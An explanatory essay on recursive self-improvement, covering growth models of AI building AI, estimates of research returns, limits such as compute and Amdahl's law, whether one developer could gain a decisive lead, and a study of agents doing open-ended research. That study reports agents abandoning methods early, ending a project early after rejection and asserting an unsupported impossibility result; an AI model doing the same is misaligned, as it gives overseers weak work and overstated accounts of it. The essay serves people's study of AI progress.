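# What Could Slow an AI That Builds Its Own Successors, and Whether One System Would Pull Ahead

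## What building a successor involves

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to improve the AI that will do the next round of improving. The idea was speculative for decades, but it now describes part of the daily work at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed in 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its software. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts this claim and questions how much follows from it. One dispute about the practice is over speed, and whether AI that builds better AI would make progress faster and faster without more people or more chips. Another is over power, and whether the first developer to achieve this would leave all the others behind.

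I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage. Its steps are these:

1. Imagine a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
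4. Those machines could do the same in their turn (Good leaves the repetition implicit), and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow has an unstated premise. An explosion requires each machine to find the next improvement at least as easily as its predecessor found the last. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves open how much better the new machine is and how long the work takes. The condition can hold even if the problems get harder, as long as the designers improve faster than the difficulty grows.

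Ord uses a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, computer chips double in speed in two years, and AI running on those chips then takes over the work of improving them. The faster chips double the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. This result depends on the premise that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord points out that real chip research has needed growing amounts of labour and capital to keep up its pace. If every doubling took twice the work of the last, each would still take the AI researchers two years. If it took three times the work, the intervals would lengthen to three years and then to four and a half.

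Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in general terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that Good's machine need not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop runs short of something it needs.

### Four things under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and people have since used it in many different ways. Two of the economists just mentioned wrote a note on the confusion for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They report that the researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the phrase for any feedback from AI into AI development, while Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Favaro and Clark, who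 write for Anthropic, reserve it for AI development that runs without people. The phrase has at least four different meanings, and the economists gave up on it as a technical term.

AI already helps researchers. The most detailed look at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while human researchers stayed in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up AI caused, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

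Full automation of AI research would mean that AI does everything the researchers do now. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different threshold, automatability, as the point at which AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass that threshold and still employ people, because of regulation or because it is slow to change. METR judged that Anthropic had not reached it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

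Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up without any increase in outside inputs, such as researchers or chips. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next, and the required strength can be stated as an exact mathematical condition.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Something will stop the real process before it reaches the infinity in the equations.

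Reaching one of these four stages does not guarantee reaching the next. An assistant can take over nearly all the programming and still leave people to choose which experiments are worth running. If AI replaces the researchers at the same cost and with the same output, progress continues at the old pace even with full automation. Running many more copies would raise the output, but the copies need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Acceleration may also start and then fade, since the feedback can weaken as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues consider this likely.

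Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work, because the number of human researchers in the model is constant and nonzero.

### How a model is made

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set most of those numbers by pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other material, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. The pretrained network has learned a great deal but has had little practice at carrying out tasks.

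In reinforcement learning, the model practices by attempting tasks. A program or a person scores the attempts, and further training makes the patterns that led to high scores more likely. Much of the recent gain in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio warns that a model that improves at such tasks won't necessarily improve at the other things a researcher does.

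Using the finished model, whether for a paying customer or for the developer's own research, is called inference. Training, inference and experiments all use compute, which means calculations and, more loosely, the chips that carry them out. A chip running the model for customers can't also run an experiment, so developers have to divide their chips among these uses.

A developer who wants a better model can use more compute to train it or find methods that need less. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues write that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at the pretraining task by a factor of 700. If AI could push such gains far enough on a fixed stock of chips, it would cause a software-only explosion.

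One generation, from the first proposals to a successor that people or other AI systems can use, runs roughly as follows.

1. Ideas: a researcher or an AI system proposes a change to the network, the training method or the tasks.
2. Experiments: the developer tries the proposals out, mostly at small scale. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes this work as painstaking, with thousands of tests, endless adjustment of settings and comparison of one model's outputs with another's.
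3. Data: staff and AI systems gather, clean or generate the material for pretraining and build the tasks for reinforcement learning.
4. Training run: the developer commits a large block of chips to the full-sized model, first for pretraining and then for reinforcement learning.
5. Evaluation: testers find out what the model can do and whether it is safe to use.
6. Release: the model goes to customers, or only to the developer's own staff, and can start work on the next generation.

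In real projects, the six steps overlap and developers return to earlier ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. That is a new model every month or two, though each may have taken much longer to prepare. According to the same report, Anthropic's staff were already working with an unreleased model, so a model can be used in research before its public release. All six steps also depend on the supply of chips, which has a far slower cycle.

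### Delays, scarce inputs and ceilings

A friction is anything that makes a generation slower, more expensive or less productive than the AI's ability alone would allow. Frictions work in different ways, and these differences matter more than the number of frictions.

Some steps in building a successor take a minimum amount of time, however able the designer is. Ord calls the time needed for one improvement loop its generation time. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Ord thinks the quick loops can't replace the slow ones, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed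 the same.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time, because only so many generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. Progress still continues. If every generation doubles some measure of capability, and AI cuts the generation time from twelve months to three but can cut it no further, growth rises from twofold a year to sixteenfold a year and stays there.

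So a delay caps the speed, and in this example it also ends the acceleration, which came entirely from shortening the generations. Ord finds this outcome quite plausible. But if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last, progress would keep accelerating even if every generation took three months.

A scarce input can end the process more directly if better AI can't substitute for it. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including human judgement, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers themselves. None of these necessarily limits progress. Better AI might choose its experiments more skilfully, and it might also earn money to buy more chips.

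*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) shows how much limited compute for experiments can reduce the gains from faster research work, even without stopping progress. Suppose AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute and the rest from better methods, so the methods must be improving at perhaps two to three times their old rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research output rises only with the square root of labour. The researchers' own work must then have sped up four to nine times to double the overall pace. The equal weighting is an assumption, and it is generous in that extra labour always raises output under Cotra's formula, whereas extra labour eventually adds almost nothing when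 another input is truly irreplaceable.

Ceilings are limits on what is possible. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop far short of the limits of intelligence, though discussions often assume it would reach them. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible program for the same chips. The available training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge, particularly knowledge that people never put into words. Progress may also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. In each case, progress would level off and extra speed would not help.

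### Which limits researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about where the constraints lie. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at one of five leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and four had left such a company. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven through their publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

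Sixteen of the interviews touched on constraints. Compute came up in 11 and data in 5. Some interviewees saw compute as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth. One company researcher saw no limit except possibly data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Interviewees also disagreed about how capable an AI must be before it can improve without people. One expected that human time would stop being a constraint once the model could judge and rank its own answers. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The constraints that Field and colleagues set out do not include the kind of waiting time Ord studies.

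These counts show how many interviewees mentioned each constraint, not how much it would slow progress, and someone who never mentioned data may still think it important. The sample was not random, fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and the first author alone drew up the categories. The split by employer is more informative. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is common and rewarded. The interviews took place before the period in which METR measured Anthropic's speed-up, so some of the doubts concern systems that developers have since replaced.

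### Speed and the number of winners

Concentration of power came up in six of the interviews. Interviewees worried that the first company or state to automate AI research would improve too fast for anyone else to catch up, and one former company researcher feared that the leader would keep control permanently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a single agent or decision-making body at the top level that no rival can effectively challenge. It might be an AI system, a company, a state or a world government. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems, developers or states have comparable power and none can overrule the rest. An intermediate case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete dominance. The holder may choose not to dominate, so the lead does not by itself create a singleton.

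When progress is faster, the same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival is about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and twice as capable if it grows sixteenfold every year. This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

But the calculation assumes a three-month lead, and the speed of progress does not determine how long the lead is. In twelve of the interviews, participants raised the possibility that companies would keep their best models to themselves to protect an advantage, which would tend to lengthen the lead. In three, they suggested that rivals might learn secrets through departing staff, espionage or independent discovery, which would tend to shorten it. If rivals stay only days behind, several developers could go through an intelligence explosion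 more or less together. Slow progress can also end in a singleton, for instance if one state gains control of the world's chip supply, or if governments agree to set up a common authority over all of them. Bostrom thought a fast rise would favour a single winner, while the economist Robin Hanson expected many. They disagreed as much about how well a developer could keep an advantage as about how quickly AI would improve.

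## How strong the feedback must be

A growth model that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 gives an exact test of whether AI designers improve faster than their problems get harder. He built it for human research, and Cunningham and colleagues are among several teams that have since applied it to AI. Written as a growth rate, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 it produces progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 1, once efficiency has doubled, the same effort yields half the percentage growth it did before.

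Economists call such exponents elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

With a fixed team of researchers, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, effort must grow too, at a rate where λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, so researchers can estimate r from the history of human research, before AI has automated any of it.

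If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, provided the gain applies to running models as well as training them. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Solomonoff's toy model of chips that speed up their own designers has β = 0, which means improvements don't get harder as efficiency rises. The variant in which each doubling takes three times the work of the last has an r of about 0.63.

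The constant c affects the speed of progress but not the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same result with a different model, in which extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and an AI system could cross the threshold before anyone noticed a change in speed.

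The threshold r = 1 applies only if research effort rises one for one with efficiency. In general, r multiplied by the elasticity of research effort with respect to algorithmic efficiency must exceed 1. If a one per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, because people or scarce experiments still supply the rest, r must exceed 2. If better AI produces better ideas, effort could rise more than one for one, and the threshold for r would fall below 1.

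### Ten doublings on fixed chips

Small differences in r matter a great deal because they compound. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 11 years | 37 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 3 years 3 months | 15 years |
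| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |
| 2 | half as long | 9 hours | 12 months |

At r = 1.5, the equation reaches infinity less than a month after the tenth doubling. It includes no minimum generation time, so the shortest doubling times in the table are mathematical results rather than plausible development schedules.

An r below 1 can still allow a burst of fast progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes only a month, because AI researchers by then far outnumber human ones. They set λ to 1, which makes β larger than in the table, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The second takes 41 days and the fifth 100. Efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare very roughly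 to a year of recent progress from algorithms, chips and spending combined.

The size of that initial jump depends on λ, whatever the value of r. If a developer suddenly had 100 times the research effort, progress would be 100 times as fast at λ = 1 but only ten times as fast at λ = 0.5.

### Research productivity in other industries

Diminishing returns are normal in human research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort had risen substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity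 at about 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

These figures rule out β = 0, so ideas do get harder to find, but they don't put r below the threshold of 1. Four decades of Moore's Law amount to about twenty doublings of chip density, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings of effort, so r is nearly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates from Davidson's earlier work, which compared falling costs with cumulative research spending. Those estimates put r at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be too high.

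Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Needing more people for that larger gain seems an odd reason to call ideas scarce. The objection has some force against saying that ideas get "harder" to find. But doublings are the right unit for AI that does its own research, because doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do, however efficient it already was.

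### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson's most relevant evidence comes from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI measured efficiency gains in that field from 2012 to 2022 and used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

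- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation of resources
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of around 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they warn readers to treat with particular caution.

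They then adjust for what these measurements leave out. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better fine-tuning and scaffolds, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and each new scale of hardware may also have opened up easy discoveries that a fixed stock would not.

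The adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the answer. With the assumptions in the table, the final range runs from ten doublings in 37 years to ten in one year. The image recognition figure measures training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a chip can support depends on how efficiently they run. A count of human researchers also ignores differences in their ability. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible but doesn't rule out a value below 1.

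### How fast algorithms have improved

Another way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives the r of 1 they use in their 2026 calibration. But estimates of algorithmic progress in the studies they collect vary enough to move r across the threshold.

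Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level by a factor of 3 a year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year for the whole process of building a model, and Ho (2026) estimated a factor of 10. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that gains in pretraining alone were 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for models at the frontier. If research effort triples every year, a tenfold annual gain implies an r of about 2.1, and a gain of 1.5 times implies an r below 0.4.

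The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Pretraining figures leave out reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and scaffolds. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular field as much as multiplying training compute by more than five. But the estimates of 3.5 and 10 both cover the whole process, so a difference in coverage can't explain the gap between them.

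Researchers also disagree because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. They usually can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much of the gain in capability came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain, and a study that underestimates a new model's training compute will overestimate algorithmic progress.

The usual calculation also assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every model size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the factor varies with size. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds compute in this formula, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. That would stop a software-only explosion even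 if researchers kept finding better methods. However, developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

An r above 1 can't last forever. At the limit of what a given stock of chips can do, more research brings no improvement and r is zero. For example, if a kernel, the low-level program that carries out a network's arithmetic on the chip, already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, further research can at most double its speed. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many classes of algorithm in which close to half had improved very little over several decades on problems with large datasets, while around a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average.

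Nobody knows where the overall ceiling for AI lies. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to place it just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. People were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and nothing suggests they are the most intelligent possible. Training the first such AI systems will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests room for improvement.

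Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the limit in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* One of them explained in an online comment that they had asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain, then had others review the answers. He called the estimate especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, with more weight on very large explosions.

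Progress can stop amplifying itself long before it reaches a limit. Burtsev compares how much each gain boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress amplifies itself while the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. In his example with a finite limit, the rate at which progress gets harder is inversely proportional to the distance remaining. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and the boost stays constant, the ratio falls to 1 after a third of the distance. Progress then continues without amplifying itself, though a new architecture could move the limit and let progress amplify itself again.

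A growth spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that a model needs, with efficiencies A1 and A2, whose computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A then follows

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose each process accounts for half the cost and AI can improve only the second. The first doubling of A2 cuts the total cost by a quarter. After ten doublings, the second process costs almost nothing, but the first costs as much as before, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. The elasticity of A to A2 equals the second process's share of the cost, which has fallen from a half to about a thousandth. Had the second process started with 99 per cent of the cost, progress would still have stalled eventually, but overall efficiency could first have risen almost a hundredfold.

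Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more. Acceleration would then stall unless AI also learned to improve the slower parts.

### Returns to intelligence

In the fixed-chip calculation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of equally able AI researchers. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make each AI researcher more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) frames how much that would help as a question of the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

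Yudkowsky's case for high returns starts from a puzzle about Moore's Law. A hostile blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), quotes the passage. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that continued the historical trend until $1,000 computers matched a human brain, and then until they were a billion times as powerful. But human researchers produced that trend with brains that never got faster. If the research ran on the chips it was improving, the trend would stay the same only if r equalled 1. At the r of about 5 that the history of chips implies, and with no duplicated work, each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the last. The cost and time of manufacturing chips are therefore a better objection to that kind of explosion than the growing scarcity of ideas.

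The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains Moore's Law by the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as an industry's total output grows. On this view, progress stayed fast because the industry kept putting in more work. The essay cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, who found in a variety of industries that production doubles in less time than costs take to halve. Efficiency therefore doubles less than once per doubling of production, which looks like an r below 1. But this evidence concerns production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson point out that experience curves largely reflect what workers learn by making things. The essay's other argument, that high intelligence may require high complexity, which could make each further gain harder, applies more directly to AI.

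Yudkowsky also looked for evidence in human evolution and chess programs, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), an announcement from the institute that published his paper. Neither settles the question. Only humans have developed science and engineering, which could mean that a modest gain in intelligence brings enormous returns. But biology doesn't explain all of human progress, much of which came from larger populations, specialisation and culture. In chess, the rate of improvement depends on the scale used. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Ord notes that Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

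Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, so that past observations could show which curves were wrong. Estimates of r partly do this for the amount of research effort, but almost nothing comparable exists for the quality of the AI doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest part of their condition to measure, because the science of AI capabilities is still new.

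## Doing the research: what AI still needs people for

How much research effort AI can add depends on which parts of the research it can do. An AI research project involves choosing a question, designing experiments to answer it, writing, running and debugging the code, interpreting the results, and deciding when to stop or start again. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at some leading companies and handles much of the running and debugging. It can also propose sensible questions and experiments, but people still choose among them. AI is worst at drawing conclusions from disappointing results and recognising that an approach has failed.

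AI systems quickly learned to rerun other people's experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how daily work has also changed. Researchers there hand tasks to agents, AI systems that work through many steps using tools such as a programming environment. At the start of the year, the median researcher (ranked by use) relied on coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Several teams that hold office hours for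 researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

Agents do far less of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That share is a rough guide to how much planning agents do, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

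Anthropic has compared AI and human judgement on a smaller decision, the choice of the next step in a research session. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. So AI may already be better than people at deciding what to do next in a project under way, but choosing the project, or seeing that it should end, is a different skill.

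### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up some steps, the others set the pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If AI takes over a share p of the original working time and does that part s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes two weeks, so it goes five times as fast. A faster AI can't raise that figure, because its part already takes no time. If AI did its part ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project would take 2.8 weeks, or go about 3.6 times as fast.

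| Share of the original time that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

But the human share of research can shrink quickly. If people still have to do two weeks of a ten-week project, AI can speed it up at most fivefold. If a new model takes over one of those weeks, the limit doubles to tenfold, and each further halving of the human share doubles it again. Research could therefore speed up only moderately for a long time and then very sharply as AI approaches the last few tasks.

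But the last few tasks are the hardest for AI, so past progress is a poor guide to how soon AI will take them over. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to fill more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. In the ten-week project, those tasks go from taking a fifth of the time to taking all of it.

The law also assumes that the project needs the same work as before. If code is quick to write, a researcher might try ten experiments instead of deliberating over which one to run, which would reduce the need for good judgement. But checking the AI's work adds a new task. One week of checking would lengthen the project from two weeks to three and cut the speed-up from 5 to 3.3.

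### A test on two unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can score. In 2025, Transformer reported that AI models beat people for the first two hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and then fell behind. By 2026, agents had outperformed human experts at some tasks of this kind, including training a small language model as fast as possible. These tasks supply the question and the measure of success, so they leave out much of what researchers do. Participants in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had suggested adding harder, open-ended tasks.

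In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding test. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

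Anonymous peer review would have been a weaker test. In 2025, two companies got AI-written papers past anonymous reviewers, one at a workshop and one at a conference, but a company can submit many papers and report only its successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half the papers accepted in the first.

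One of the two questions was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, by changing the numbers inside the network. The other was how to build a detector for models that work with tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. The detector had to raise an alarm when a model became less accurate because new data differed from the examples it had seen, but ignore differences that didn't reduce accuracy.

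Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for graphics chips, its own virtual computer, web access and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. It could check its spending and the remaining time at any point. The agents had five days, and the team added a sixth when both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated too weak to accept.

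The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and produced complete papers along with code to reproduce every result. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. The only technical obstacle people had to remove was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

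The research itself was much weaker. The reviewer of the persona paper gave it 2 out of 6 (reject), and the reviewer of the detector paper gave it 1 (strong reject). Both found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to the ones they had started with themselves, but the problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty.

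The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had meant to compare three methods, but dropped the other two when the first gave some basic positive results. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, after small tests on data with artificial changes. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a new kind of solution. It wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". In his own experience the signals the agent tried don't work either, but a handful of failures can't rule out every other signal.

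The agents also had enough criticism to work with. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but contributed little. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

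So these agents could apparently recognise weak research better than they could repair it. If AI reviewers are reliable, developers could use their verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, and AI might learn research judgement quickly. But the human experts rejected both papers, so the test can't show whether an AI reviewer is discerning or just rejects everything.

Kirgis and colleagues then gave the detector question to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset with the right kind of change in it, but otherwise it failed in similar ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little money left when it began to test one at a larger scale.

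### How far two cases go

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches to the questions. Some members of the core team, who chose the papers and interpreted the logs, disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also required each agent to produce a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

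Some of the conditions held the agents back. The bug in OpenClaw forced the detector agent to restart fourteen times and the persona agent five times, each time with only a short summary and its project files. The original authors had also used far more chip time than the agents did. Neither disadvantage explains the results very well, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments.

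A more serious reason for caution is that the result may not hold for better models. Pilot runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers, so greater ability does help. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The failures were those of mid-2026 agents, and developers have since released stronger models.

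It is also unclear how much the development of leading models depends on this kind of research. A developer might make most of its progress by improving well-defined measures, such as training speed, which agents are already good at. Or progress might depend on a few people with unusual judgement. Tom Davidson told Transformer in 2025 that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. If he is right, the part of research that AI does worst takes few working hours but matters a great deal, and a company can't easily hire more people to do it.

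### What the developers measure

AI's share of the work seems to be growing fast, according to Anthropic's figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

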